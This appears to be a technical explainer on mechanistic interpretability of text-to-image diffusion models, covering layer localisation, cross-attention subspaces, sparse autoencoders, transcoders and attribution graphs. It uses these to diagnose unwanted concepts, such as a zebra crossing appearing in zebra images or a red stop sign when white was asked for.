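Seeing the effect of a word requires changing the prompt and generating the image again. Fathi and colleagues did this with a picture of a table and a round clock. When they ran all the denoising steps with the prompt "a square table and another object", squared shapes appeared on the clock and the table stayed almost unchanged. When they left out "square", the clock stayed as it was. They tested only one picture, but the comparison shows which word caused the distortion, which the attention maps could not show.

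### Corrupting and restoring layers

Researchers had used a method called causal mediation analysis to find where language models store facts. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted it to Stable Diffusion with three runs:

1. A clean run uses the normal prompt and stores the activations of every layer.
2. A corrupted run adds random noise to the embedding of one word or name, such as "Van Gogh", so that the picture loses the style.
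3. A restored run repeats the corrupted one but copies one layer's activations from the clean run at every step.

If the style returns, that layer's activations were enough to bring it back. The size of the effect is the change in CLIP score, the measured similarity between the image and the original prompt $c$:

$$\text{effect}=\left|\,\mathrm{CLIP}(x_{\text{restored}},c)-\mathrm{CLIP}(x_{\text{corrupted}},c)\,\right|.$$

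In the U-Net, the layers with a clear effect were spread throughout the network and differed between kinds of content. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought back styles but not objects, colours or actions. Restoring the cross-attention layer in the middle of the network brought back only actions. In the CLIP text encoder, only the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject, had a clear effect, and it affected every kind of content. Editing that layer removed styles and objects, but the same edits to other encoder layers did not.

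Only some models have the single encoder state. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found it again in Stable Diffusion 2.1 but not in SDXL, which combines two CLIP encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses T5. They concluded that it arises only when a model relies on one CLIP encoder. Only about 5% of the layers in SDXL's U-Net had an effect, and none in DeepFloyd's had a strong one. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 pair CLIP with T5, so there is little reason to expect a single state in either.

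Restoring a layer can also overstate its role. Activations from the clean run contain much of the picture forming in that run, so copying them may bring back something that an earlier layer introduced. In the 2023 experiments, copying the activations of certain layers recovered nearly the original picture even after the researchers added noise to the entire text embedding.

The 2024 paper replaced the procedure with a simpler one called LocoGen, which feeds the embedding of a different prompt to a few neighbouring cross-attention layers and keeps the original prompt in all the others. To find the layers that control a painter's style, for instance, LocoGen gives those few layers "in the style of painting" instead of the painter's name. It tests every group of neighbouring layers to find the smallest one that removes the style.

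In Stable Diffusion 1.5, layers 6 and 7 controlled objects, and layers 8 and 9 controlled style. Of SDXL's 70 cross-attention layers, layers 15 to 19 controlled objects and layers 45 to 47 controlled style. DeepFloyd again had no fixed location. The layers that determined who appeared as "the British Monarch" differed from those that determined who appeared as "the President of the United States".

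These results don't necessarily contradict the 2023 finding that most cross-attention layers hardly matter, because the two methods test different things. Restoring one layer in a corrupted run leaves the corrupted text in every other layer, so restoring one may not be enough. Changing the text in a few layers of an uncorrupted run tests whether the image can keep the style without the original text in those layers.

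The swap suits the zebra problem well. It gives a few layers the prompt "a horse and a street" and the rest "a zebra and a street". If changing the prompt for some group of layers removes the crossing but keeps the zebra, the crossing depends on the text input to those layers. A person or a tested judge should label the crossings, since a CLIP score for the whole prompt could miss them. FLUX.1 has no separate cross-attention layers, and its text vectors change from block to block, so each block's replacement vectors would have to come from the same block in a run with the other prompt.

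### Directions inside cross-attention

A layer that controls objects controls many of them, so knowing the layer doesn't isolate the crossing. Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, looked inside individual heads. In each head, the value matrix and an output matrix together turn a token's vector $c$ into a change in the image representation. This step is linear, and a standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits it into separate components:

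$$c\;\mapsto\;\sum_i \sigma_i\,\langle c,u_i\rangle\,v_i .$$

Each component $i$ measures how far the text vector points along a direction $u_i$, multiplies the result by a fixed strength $\sigma_i$, and adds that much of the direction $v_i$ to the image. The formula doesn't include the attention map or the step number, so the analysis can be done without generating images.

To find the components for a concept, Bae and colleagues compared prompts with and without it, such as "a mountain in Van Gogh style" and "a mountain". They averaged the token vectors of each prompt and calculated

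$$\delta_i=\sigma_i\left(\langle \bar c_{\text{concept}},u_i\rangle-\langle \bar c_{\text{base}},u_i\rangle\right).$$

For example, a component with strength 2 whose dot product rises from 0.1 to 0.6 has a $\delta_i$ of 1. The components with the largest absolute values of $\delta_i$ across all heads form the concept's subspace.

The researchers checked in several ways that these components carry the concept. When they kept only the components for neon light, Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew glowing outlines with little else in the scene. The components for nudity pointed towards the vectors for words such as "nude" and "topless". Different concepts mostly used different components, though the Van Gogh and Monet concepts shared a noticeable number.

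Setting the top 15–20% of components to zero removed the concept from the pictures, but zeroing more than 30% could spoil them. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, zeroing the top 20% for nudity reduced the share of images that a nudity detector flagged from 25.0% to 4.2% on one set of prompts. On the hardest set, the share fell only from 97.9% to 41.1%. An existing method that steers the model during generation did better on every set.

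The result is weaker evidence about location than it sounds, because a fifth of all components is a large part of the cross-attention system. Nulling the same number of randomly chosen components would show how much of the effect is specific to nudity. The overlap between the components for similar painters also suggests that removing those for "crossing" might weaken other striped things, possibly including the zebra.

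To test for an unrequested concept such as a pedestrian crossing, one could find its components by comparing "a street with a pedestrian crossing" with "a street", then measure whether "a zebra and a street" activates them more than the control prompts do. Because the step from text to image is linear, any interaction between "zebra" and "street" in these measurements must already be present in the encoder's output. The analysis will therefore miss the cause if the later, nonlinear layers of the denoiser combine the animal and the road into a crossing.

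### How sparse autoencoders work

Sparse autoencoders are trained on the denoiser's activations after it has combined text and image. They learn a dictionary of directions that people or programs label afterwards, so no one has to name a concept first.

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained such networks on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their input $x$ is the change that one block makes to the representation at one image position, a vector of 1,280 numbers. The encoder turns it into 5,120 feature strengths:

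$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\left(\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\right)\right).$$

$W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b$ are learned. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest strengths, here 10 or 20, and sets the others to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the input:

$$\hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b .$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature direction. Because each input can use only a few features, training favours directions that are useful on their own, and many of these match something recognisable.

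The training loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\tfrac{1}{32}\,\lVert e-\hat e\rVert^2,\qquad e=x-\hat x .$$

The first part of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second part trains features that have stopped being active and would otherwise no longer be updated. It uses the 256 features that have been inactive longest to rebuild the remaining error $e$.

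Activations differ greatly between the first and last steps, and different blocks represent different things. Tinaz and colleagues therefore trained a separate autoencoder for each of three blocks at the first, middle and final steps. Guidance combines the denoiser's outputs with and without the prompt, and they separated these two kinds of run as well. Each autoencoder took between 20 minutes and an hour to train on one graphics card, so collecting the activations from 200,000 prompts probably took more computation.

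The dictionaries are incomplete. In the U-Net's middle block, with the prompt and 20 active features, the rebuilt activations accounted for only 57–63% of the variance. The rest could include information about a crossing, so the block may represent one even if no crossing feature is found.

### When layout, style and texture form

To label the features, Tinaz and colleagues generated images from 40,000 further prompts and used other programs to outline and name the objects in them. They gave a feature an object's name if the positions where the feature was active overlapped the object's outline by more than 0.5. They could then use the features at an early step to predict where objects would appear in the finished picture.

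On 5,000 new prompts, features from the middle block at the first step predicted the outlines with an intersection over union of about 0.26, even though the model's estimate of the finished picture showed nothing recognisable at that point. The prediction is still rough. The middle block has only 8 by 8 positions, and marking the whole image scored 0.20 in Tang and colleagues' test, which used different pictures. Accuracy rose until about halfway through the process and then levelled off.

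A prediction doesn't show that the features affect the result, so the researchers also changed the features. In the layout test, they strengthened an object's features in one quarter of the image and weakened them elsewhere, for ten objects and all four quarters. In the style test, they strengthened features across the whole image for a cartoon look, for sea and sand, or for paintings, using 1,000 prompts.

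| Stage | Object ends up in the chosen quarter (chance: 25%) | Image moves closer to the target style | Average rise in style similarity | Overall change to the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.39 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.11 |

The last column is LPIPS, which measures visible difference, with 0 meaning no change. Early style edits changed the picture drastically without giving it the intended style. Middle edits changed the style and mostly kept the layout. Final edits altered only fine texture.

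In the style percentages, any rise in CLIP similarity counted as a success, however small, so an edit with no real effect could reach about 50% by chance. The stages differ more clearly in the average rise, which is about three times as large in the middle as at either end.

Part of the drop from 80% to 35% in the layout comparison may come from a weaker edit, because the researchers set the edit strength to 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. They report that the middle-stage edits already distorted the picture without moving the objects, which suggests that a stronger edit wouldn't have helped much. The early edits needed such a high setting probably because the U-Net's skip connections, which carry information around the middle block, let the original layout through. The run without the prompt was also unedited.

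A zebra crossing involves both layout and texture. If it behaves like the objects in this test, it has to be removed in the early steps. A late edit might fade the paint but would leave a crossing-shaped patch on the road. In the four-step version of FLUX.1, the early stage may be only a single step.

### Following a feature through time

Using a separate dictionary for each step makes it harder to track a concept across steps. The feature for sea and sand, for example, is number 524 in the dictionary for the middle step, while its closest match in the dictionary for the first step is number 2,366. Tinaz and colleagues matched features by comparing the words in their labels, which is only approximate. Two methods from 2026 use one dictionary for the whole process.

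Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, built theirs for diffusion transformers, mainly PixArt. Before encoding an activation, TIDE adjusts it for the current step $t$:

$$x_{\text{mod}}=x\,(1+\mathrm{scale}(t))+\mathrm{shift}(t).$$

A small network learns the two functions, so the dictionary doesn't have to store a noisy and a clean version of each feature. Training took 40 hours on eight A100 graphics cards, far more than the small autoencoders for Stable Diffusion 1.4 required.

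Huang and colleagues also measured the effect of replacing the original activations with the rebuilt ones, without any edits. At PixArt's fourth block, FID, a measure of image quality in which lower is better, worsened from 7.3 to 10.5, but at the last block it barely changed. In FLUX.1-dev, FID rose only from 10.09 to 10.13, but the score for giving objects the right colours fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Anyone who tests a feature this way could mistake the autoencoder's errors for the effect of the feature. Tinaz and colleagues avoided this problem by adding or subtracting feature directions in the original activation instead of replacing it.

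Yeung and colleagues studied when changes appear during image generation. They took activations from Stable Diffusion 1.5 every ten steps and joined the six vectors for each image position into one input for an autoencoder. Much of each activation carries over from the previous one, so they first used a linear formula to predict each activation from the one before it, then subtracted the prediction. The autoencoder therefore learned mainly from what was new at each stage.

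Yeung and colleagues tested their method by changing the prompt at a known point during generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, and trying to recover that point from the five features that changed most. With four possible answers, the method was right in 60% of 1,160 cases. The same kind of autoencoder without the subtraction scored 25%, which is chance. A trained classifier that could use all the features identified the point 45% of the time with this method and 63% with separate dictionaries for each step. Separate dictionaries are therefore better for locating a change, but they can't be used to follow one feature through the process. Yeung and colleagues also caution that their method shows when and where features change, but not what the features mean or cause.

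Switching the prompt during generation can show when a concept becomes fixed in the image, even without an autoencoder. An engineer could start with "a zebra and a street" and switch to "a horse and a street" after 5, 10 or 20 steps. If zebra crossings remain common after a switch at step 10 but not at step 5, the first ten steps are usually enough to fix them in place. Images generated with the horse prompt from the start provide the baseline. The test works on any model that lets the user change the prompt partway through.

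### Matching the question to the tool

| Question | Tool | Main cost | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the denoiser read "zebra"? | Attention map | One run with stored attention | What the word changes there |
| By which step is the crossing fixed? | Prompt switch during generation | A set of images for each switching point | Which layers are responsible |
| Which layers bring it in from the text? | Different prompt in a few cross-attention layers | A set of images for each group of layers | Which part of each layer matters |
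| Which directions carry it from text to image? | Singular value decomposition of each head | Little computation, plus test images | Interactions that arise later in the denoiser |
| Is a crossing forming before anyone can see it, and where? | Sparse autoencoder for one block and step | Activations from many prompts, then up to an hour of training | Whether the feature causes the crossing, until someone changes it |
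| When does a particular feature enter? | Autoencoder trained on whole trajectories | Activations from about 50,000 images | What the feature means or causes |
| Which words feed the crossing feature? | Transcoders and attribution graphs | Sparse networks for many layers | Whether the traced path is complete |

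## Tracing which prompt words feed an unwanted feature

A sparse autoencoder may show that a pedestrian-crossing feature is active while the denoiser draws a zebra and a street, but not which words activated it. DifFRACT, a method by Mazur and colleagues, addresses this by working backward through FLUX-schnell from one feature and calculating how much each earlier feature contributed to it. The result is an attribution graph. In a similar case from their paper, a stop sign stays red although the prompt asks for a white one.

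### Why transcoders can link features

In each of FLUX.1's double-stream blocks, attention first moves information between positions. A small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. Both add their output to a running vector, so a later block receives the sum of everything earlier blocks added.

An MLP makes it hard to trace how one feature affects another. Suppose one sparse autoencoder finds a stripe feature before an MLP and another finds a crossing feature after it. Because the MLP is nonlinear, the stripe feature's effect on the crossing feature depends on the rest of the input, so it might activate the crossing feature on one prompt and have no effect on another. An engineer can measure the connection for one prompt at a time, but those measurements don't give a general rule.

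Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, got around this in language models with transcoders. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from itself. A transcoder instead predicts the MLP's output $y$ from its input $x$:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat y=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Each feature $i$ has two vectors. Its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, here $e_i$, determines what activates it, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, here $d_i$, is the direction it adds to the running vector. If only addition lies between two transcoders, feature $i$ in the earlier one contributes

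$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$$

to feature $j$ in the later one. Only the strength $z_i$ depends on the prompt. The dot product is fixed once training ends, so it describes the connection for every prompt.

The same calculation can show, without running the model, which words activate a feature. For one feature in the language model GPT-2 small, the word pieces with the strongest connections included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggests that it responds to Polish surnames. Transcoder features were also no harder to understand than sparse autoencoder features. In a blind comparison on another model, Dunefsky and colleagues saw a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 of the others.

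For FLUX-schnell, Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders, one for text and one for images in each of the first 16 blocks. Each transcoder has 49,152 features and takes the step number as an input. Training six of them takes about ten hours on one H100 GPU, so the full set takes a little over two days. They have released the trained transcoders and a worked example, so anyone diagnosing this model can skip the training.

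The transcoders reproduce the MLPs' output more accurately for text than for images, missing at most about 1% of the variance for text and between 4% and 30% for images. The text figure may overstate their accuracy, since most text positions hold only padding. With all 32 transcoders in place of the MLPs, FLUX-schnell still generated images with much the same composition, but fine details changed.

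### A copy that is exact for one prompt

A model that draws slightly different pictures is a poor basis for a diagnosis. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, had dealt with this problem in language models by building a local replacement model, which matches the original on a single prompt. DifFRACT builds one for each prompt and denoising step it examines:

1. Run the original model and store its intermediate values.
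2. Freeze the attention weights. Each position still takes information from the same positions in the same proportions, but the information itself can change.
3. Freeze the normalisation. FLUX.1 divides each vector by a measure of its spread, and the replacement model keeps using the stored divisor.
4. Replace each MLP in the 16 blocks with its transcoder plus the stored error, which is whatever the transcoder got wrong on this run.

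As long as the same features stay active, they are now connected only by addition and multiplication by constants. On the chosen prompt, the replacement model matches the original except for rounding errors. When Mazur and colleagues used it for a single step, the final latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.985 to the originals if that step was the first, and 1.000 if it was the last.

Ameisen and colleagues caution that matching outputs don't prove that the two models work the same way. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a transcoder can predict a layer accurately by using a shortcut that the layer doesn't use, and one proposed remedy is to train it to match the layer's derivatives as well as its outputs. DifFRACT doesn't do this, so its graphs are hypotheses, which Mazur and colleagues test by changing features in the original model.

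### The attribution formula

The calculation begins with a target feature at one image or text position. Let $h$ be the target's value before ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A source feature $i$ in block $\ell$, at position $p$, contributes

$$A_i(p)=z_i(p)\;\big(g_{\ell+1}(p)\odot m_\ell\big)^{\top}d_i .$$

- $z_i(p)$ is the strength of the source feature in this run.
- $d_i$ is the direction that the feature adds.
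- $m_\ell$ is a gate, a list of factors by which FLUX.1 multiplies the MLP's output before adding it to the running vector. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying number by number.
- $g_{\ell+1}(p)$ is a gradient. It measures how much $h$ would change if each number in the running vector at position $p$ rose slightly on entry to the next block.

Everything after $z_i(p)$ works out to a single number, the weight of the connection. To use invented numbers, a feature active on "zebra" with strength 4 and a weight of 0.5 towards the crossing feature contributes 2, while a feature active on "gravel" with strength 3 and a weight of −1 contributes −3.

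This weight depends on the prompt, unlike the dot product in the simpler formula, because the gradient passes through the frozen attention weights. The same path lets a text feature contribute directly to an image feature.

Two other kinds of source complete the sum. Error terms carry what the transcoders got wrong, and input terms carry the text vectors and the noisy latent that enter the first block. Before any simplification,

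$$h-b=\sum A_{\text{features}}+\sum A_{\text{errors}}+\sum A_{\text{inputs}},$$

where $b$ collects the constants.

The pooled CLIP vector has no term of its own. It helps set the gates and similar quantities, which the replacement model treats as constants. If a crossing enters through the pooled vector, no edge in the graph leads back to it, so this needs a separate test, such as replacing all the token vectors with padding.

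Decomposing $h$ rather than the final strength works even when the feature is inactive, because $h$ still has a value. For example, an engineer could trace the crossing feature on "a zebra and a gravel street" and see whether "gravel" lowers $h$ or just doesn't raise it.

### From one backward pass to a readable graph

One backward pass finds all the direct sources of the target. Those sources have sources of their own, and tracing them all would take more than ten thousand passes, so DifFRACT stops at 1,000. It expands 50 features at a time, choosing those with the largest estimated influence on the target.

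To estimate influence, it takes the absolute size of each edge and divides it by the total for all edges entering the same feature. With these shares in a matrix $N$, the influence along paths of every length is

$$B=N+N^2+N^3+\dots=(I-N)^{-1}-I .$$

If "zebra" accounts for half of what enters a stripe feature, and stripes account for 40% of what enters the crossing feature, that path adds 0.2. Features that DifFRACT finds but doesn't expand go into another kind of error term, so their contribution stays visible. Graphs took a median of 40 minutes each on an H100, including a check against the original model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 20 minutes for a simple question about an image.

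DifFRACT then merges each feature's contributions from all positions and prunes the result. Pruning keeps the smallest set of features that holds 80% of the influence in each stream, and then the edges that hold 98% of what remains. Error terms always stay. The medians for targets in the image stream were:

| Stage | Features and other sources | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| As traced | 10,356 | 1,442,714 |
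| Positions merged | 900 | 272,805 |
| Pruned | 310 | 16,297 |

Merging can hide the effect of a feature that helps the target at one position and hurts it at another, because the two contributions cancel. DifFRACT therefore also stores a map of where each feature was active. Even a pruned graph is too large to take in at once, so the researchers grouped related features before forming a hypothesis.

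Mazur and colleagues ran this check on 86 graphs. In the original model, they removed each graph's 30 most influential features one at a time and measured how the other features changed. The median rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.69 for image targets and 0.56 for text targets. That is good enough to rank candidate features, but features with similar predicted influence could differ tenfold in their actual effect.

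### How the researchers tested their hypotheses

An intervention multiplies a feature's strength by a chosen number, normally at every position and step. Most of the suppression experiments used multipliers from −15 to −80, which reverse the feature's contribution and make it many times stronger. If such an edit removes an object, it shows that the feature can control the object, but not that the feature's ordinary contribution produced it.

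For ten experiments, people compared 4,099 pairs of images without knowing which intervention had produced them. Three people labelled five of the experiments, and one person labelled the other five (colour priors, reflections, colour leakage, counting and negation).

### The text matters most at the start

To see when words matter, Mazur and colleagues traced 20 image features at each of FLUX-schnell's four steps. Text sources made up 89.9% of the attribution at the first step and 5.4% at the last. They repeated the analysis at matching noise levels on FLUX-dev, which takes 50 steps, and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which takes 40:

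| Noise remaining | Text share, FLUX-schnell | Text share, FLUX-dev | Text share, SD 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9% | 77.9% | 91.5% |
| About 75% | 28.6% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
| About 50% | 11.1% | 10.8% | 56.2% |
| About 25% | 5.4% | 6.1% | 36.1% |

In the two FLUX models, most of the drop happens before the second measurement, which is at step 2 in FLUX-schnell and around step 20 in FLUX-dev. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, 17% of the attribution still came directly from the text vectors at the last measurement, compared with about 1% in the FLUX models.

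The researchers then suppressed a group of text features for "cat" on 12 prompts with three seeds each. Suppression during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the 36 images, while suppression at the same strength during the last two steps removed it from none. By then the half-formed image already contains a cat, and the later steps can take the cat from that image. A graph for an unwanted crossing should therefore start from the first step, because a graph traced at the last step would mostly show that the crossing comes from an image that already contains it.

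### Objects, associations and suppressors

The graph for a text feature representing a baseball bat included other text features that were not active on the words "baseball bat" themselves. They responded to related words such as "batter", "hand" and "glove". Mazur and colleagues call these context features, and call those active on the object's own name concept features. On "a baseball bat on a table" and similar prompts, suppressing the two groups had different effects:

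| Result in 48 images per condition | Concept features suppressed | Context features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Bat's shape remains, but it no longer looks like a bat | 27.1% | 87.5% |
| Another object replaces the bat, or it disappears | 45.8% | 6.3% |

With both groups suppressed, a recognisable bat remained in 2.1% of the images. The separation is less certain than it appears in the table. When a vision-language model labelled the same images, it found the first result in only 37.5% of the images with context features suppressed, because it still labelled many of the featureless sticks as bats. The human annotators' labels matched each other far more often than they matched the model's, but the difference was in the same direction in both sets of labels.

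A graph can also contain features for a meaning that doesn't appear in the picture. For the prompt "a bat", the model drew the animal with all five seeds, but the graph also contained baseball features with positive contributions. Amplifying five of them produced the baseball meaning in 33% of images at a strength of 30 and in 70% at a strength of 100. So an association can be present in the network but too weak to show in the image. The overlap explanation of the zebra crossing requires this to be possible.

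Some connections are negative. The graph for an image-stream cat feature included a text feature that is active on "dog" and suppresses cat features. Reversing this text feature on dog prompts never produced a cat, and suppressing the dog features alone produced one in 1 of 36 images. Doing both produced a cat in 13 of 36, even though the settings were weaker than in the separate tests. An earlier version of the paper had reported that the combined edit worked on every seed tested, but the success rate was much lower in the larger blind test.

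Suppressors make it harder to repair an image in which an unrequested object has displaced a requested one. In the bus station example, another feature might still suppress the zebra even after the crossing was removed.

### Choosing a source further upstream

The feature that most obviously matches an unwanted concept isn't always the best one to suppress. Mazur and colleagues found an image-stream feature for reflections in block 12. Its largest source by far was a similar feature in block 11. They suppressed each feature on 17 prompts with five seeds. Among the images in which the reflection disappeared or clearly weakened, the water or mirror stayed intact in 38 of 44 when they suppressed the earlier feature, but in only 18 of 48 when they suppressed the later one.

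As a control, they suppressed two other block-11 features that contributed very little according to the graph, and none of the 85 images changed. One person labelled these images. The vision-language model counted far fewer reflections as removed, but it also found less damage with the earlier feature.

Editing two features together can work better than editing one more strongly. For prompts such as "a red house on the left and a blue car on the right", the researchers amplified a "right" feature and suppressed a "left" one. At a strength of 10, the paired edit put the red object on the right in 85% of images, compared with 39% when they suppressed only "left". At a strength of 30, it made 59 of 80 images unrecognisable, so the useful range was narrow.

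### The white stop sign, from diagnosis to repair

FLUX-schnell tends to draw a red stop sign when given the prompt "a white stop sign on the road". To find out why, Mazur and colleagues targeted an image-stream feature in block 10 that is active on red areas, regardless of the object.

On most prompts, this red feature depends largely on text features for the word "red", for nearby colours such as orange and purple, and for things that are usually red, such as tomatoes. The stop sign prompt doesn't contain the word "red". In its graph, features that associate the words "stop sign" with red contribute positively, and features for "white" contribute negatively. The positive contributions are larger, so the red feature becomes active despite the instruction.

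The diagnosis suggests suppressing the associations along with the red feature. Suppressing only the red feature corrected fewer than half of the images because, the researchers explain, the associations kept reactivating it. When they multiplied the red feature and three associated text features by −80, most of the signs came out white. The same approach worked for a black ladybird and a blue pomegranate, which the model also tends to make red.

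Changing four features instead of one might help regardless of how the other three were chosen. Mazur and colleagues therefore compared the graph with simpler ways of choosing three features to change alongside the red feature, using eight prompts, 30 seeds and the same strength throughout. The best of the simpler methods, which needs no graph, chose features that tended to be active together with the red feature across 48 prompts.

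| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | Not applicable |
| Red feature and three chosen by co-activation | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red feature and three chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference in colour is not statistically significant, so the graph's advantage on FLUX-schnell is mainly that it destroyed fewer objects. That result depends on one person's labels. With the vision-language model's labels, the gap shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 percentage points and was not significant. Over a third of the images had the right colour before any edit, so the 82.1% figure also overstates how many errors the method repaired.

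The replications make a stronger case for the graph. Here the vision-language model labelled every image, and the comparison includes only those that it had judged red before the edit. Each cell gives the share with the requested colour, followed by the share with a destroyed object:

| How the three companions were chosen | FLUX-schnell | FLUX-dev | SD 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No companions, red feature only | 21.6% / 0.0% | 19.3% / 2.4% | 22.2% / 0.0% |
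| Activity on the prompt's words | 52.3% / 0.0% | 19.3% / 42.2% | 36.4% / 1.0% |
| Contrast with neutral wording | 17.1% / 82.0% | 22.9% / 77.1% | 24.2% / 63.6% |
| Co-activation | 72.1% / 18.0% | 62.7% / 31.3% | 41.4% / 57.6% |
| Attribution graph | 79.3% / 13.5% | 81.9% / 7.2% | 65.7% / 33.3% |

On FLUX-dev, the graph clearly did better than co-activation on both measures. It also did better on Stable Diffusion 3.5, but a third of the objects were lost, too many for a practical repair. The labels covered only the named object, but the edit applied to the whole image. If the scene had also contained a red car, the edit might well have changed its colour too.

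### Colour leakage and negation

A graph can help identify a possible cause of an error without providing a working repair. With the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup", the graph for a blue image feature contained a few text features for red, whose contributions were ten to a hundred times smaller than the main ones. Mazur and colleagues suspected that such features cause colour leakage, the spread of one object's colour to another.

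The researchers tested this by amplifying the red features on 16 prompts with five seeds each. At a strength of 30, the blue object turned red in 25% of images, but the surroundings turned red in 62.5%. This result doesn't establish the causal direction as clearly as the researchers think, because strongly amplifying red features could make parts of an image red even if those features played no role in ordinary leakage. Suppressing those features in images that already showed leakage would be a better test.

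Given the prompt "a room without a cat", the model usually draws a cat. A text feature active on "empty" was also active on "without", so the text stream does represent the absence. Amplifying this and related features had almost no effect, with the cat missing from 12.5% of 80 images, compared with 8.75% without the edit. Suppressing the cat features removed the cat from all 80. The word "cat" therefore affected the image much more than the information about absence did.

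Attempts to make the model draw square bicycle wheels failed in a similar way. Suppressing the text features for roundness had no visible effect, and amplifying image features for angular shapes only added square outlines around round wheels.

A feature can also give less control than its name suggests. On prompts for five objects, images contained an average of 5.31 objects. Amplifying the features for "three" lowered the average to 4.33, but amplifying those for "five" raised it to 6.44. Someone who finds a feature that is active on crossings still has to check what changing it does.

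### Using graphs to look for an interaction

A graph adds up separate contributions, so a single graph can't show that a zebra and a street interact. Comparing graphs for the four prompts of the combination test might show this. Mazur and colleagues didn't run this comparison, but their method can produce the graphs for it.

The first step would be to find a crossing feature by comparing the prompts "a street with a pedestrian crossing" and "a street". Of the blocks whose features the researchers described in detail, the middle one is the most promising place to look because it had the most features for recognisable objects. Earlier features mostly represented edges and colours.

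If the overlap explanation is right, "zebra" and "street" will each contribute the same amount whether or not the other word is present, and only their sum will be large enough to activate the crossing feature. If a source appears only in the graph for both words, their meanings combined earlier, and tracing that source's incoming edges can help find where. If the same sources have the same strengths but different weights, the attention pattern or the normalisation changed, and the graph doesn't show why.

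### What a graph leaves out

An attribution graph explains only one feature at one position, for one prompt and one denoising step. The crossing may depend on several features, and its bars and its place on the road may have different sources, so a full diagnosis could require several graphs. The graphs also stop at block 15, counting from 0. A crossing that forms only in the last three double-stream blocks or the 38 single-stream blocks after them would have no feature to trace.

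Even within those blocks, the graph leaves much of an image feature unexplained. On average, features accounted for 46% of $h-b$ for image targets, the text and latent inputs for 12%, and error terms for 30%. Cut-offs and pruning removed the remaining 12%. For text targets, features accounted for 84% and error terms for less than 4%. If a large error term feeds the crossing feature, the graph may have missed the prompt words that activate it.

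Because the attention weights are frozen, a graph also can't explain why a position attended to "zebra", only what it took from "zebra". That reason can be decisive. In a six-layer image model, Li and Wang found two attention heads that turn a relation word into a directional attention pattern (*A Two-Stage Cross-Attention Circuit for Spatial-Relation Binding in Small Diffusion Transformers*). Switching off one of them lowered spatial accuracy from 84% to 35%. DifFRACT does not trace attention itself, but other methods do, and Neuronpedia (2026), which hosts interpretability tools, lists one that includes it in attribution graphs.

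The replications also have limitations. In the removal test, the graphs for Stable Diffusion 3.5 were less accurate than those for the other two models, with a median rank correlation of 0.57. They also cover only the prediction made with the prompt. Guidance also uses a prediction made without the prompt, so a feature's effect on the final image may be larger or smaller than its graph suggests.

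It is also unclear how often the method would succeed on a new problem. Mazur and colleagues found their cases by exploring about 2,000 of the roughly 1.6 million features, and the 86 graphs they checked came from those cases. Many of the selected explanations held up in blind tests on further prompts and seeds, but the tests don't show how many searches ended without an explanation. An engineer who starts with a particular unwanted crossing also can't switch to an easier one.

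## Changing the prompt or its embedding to suppress a concept

An engineer can sometimes remove an unwanted crossing without tracing it through the network, by changing the prompt or the vectors that the encoder makes from it. None of these repairs touches the denoiser's weights. From cheapest to most invasive, they are:

| Repair | What it needs | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the prompt | Nothing | One word has a second sense, or an extra detail can rule the concept out |
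| Add a negative prompt | A model that makes two predictions per step | The concept has a name that doesn't also describe a requested object |
| Use different prompts at different steps | Control over the sampling loop | The concept arrives with the layout |
| Subtract the concept from the embedding | Access to the encoder's output | The concept's direction barely overlaps with the requested ones |
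| Switch off features in the encoder | A trained sparse autoencoder | The same concept has to go from many prompts |

Replacing a faulty token vector, as Kaplan and colleagues did, requires the same access as subtraction. It is the better choice when a single known word causes the fault.

### Describing what should be there

If a word has two senses, naming the intended one is often enough to suppress the other. For example, "a fruit bat flying over a baseball stadium" is unlikely to produce a wooden bat. Adding a detail can also exclude a concept, as when "gravel" removed the crossing in DALL·E 2. But gravel also changes the street, so this works only if the user accepts the new detail.

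Automatic rewording is less reliable than rewording by a person who has seen the faulty image and at least knows which meaning to exclude. When a language model expanded Kaskov and colleagues' one-word prompts, people still counted almost as many images showing both meanings of the word.

### Telling the model to leave something out

Negating the concept, as in "a zebra and a street with no crossing", adds the word "crossing" to a prompt that didn't contain it, and image models respond to that word far more than to the "no".

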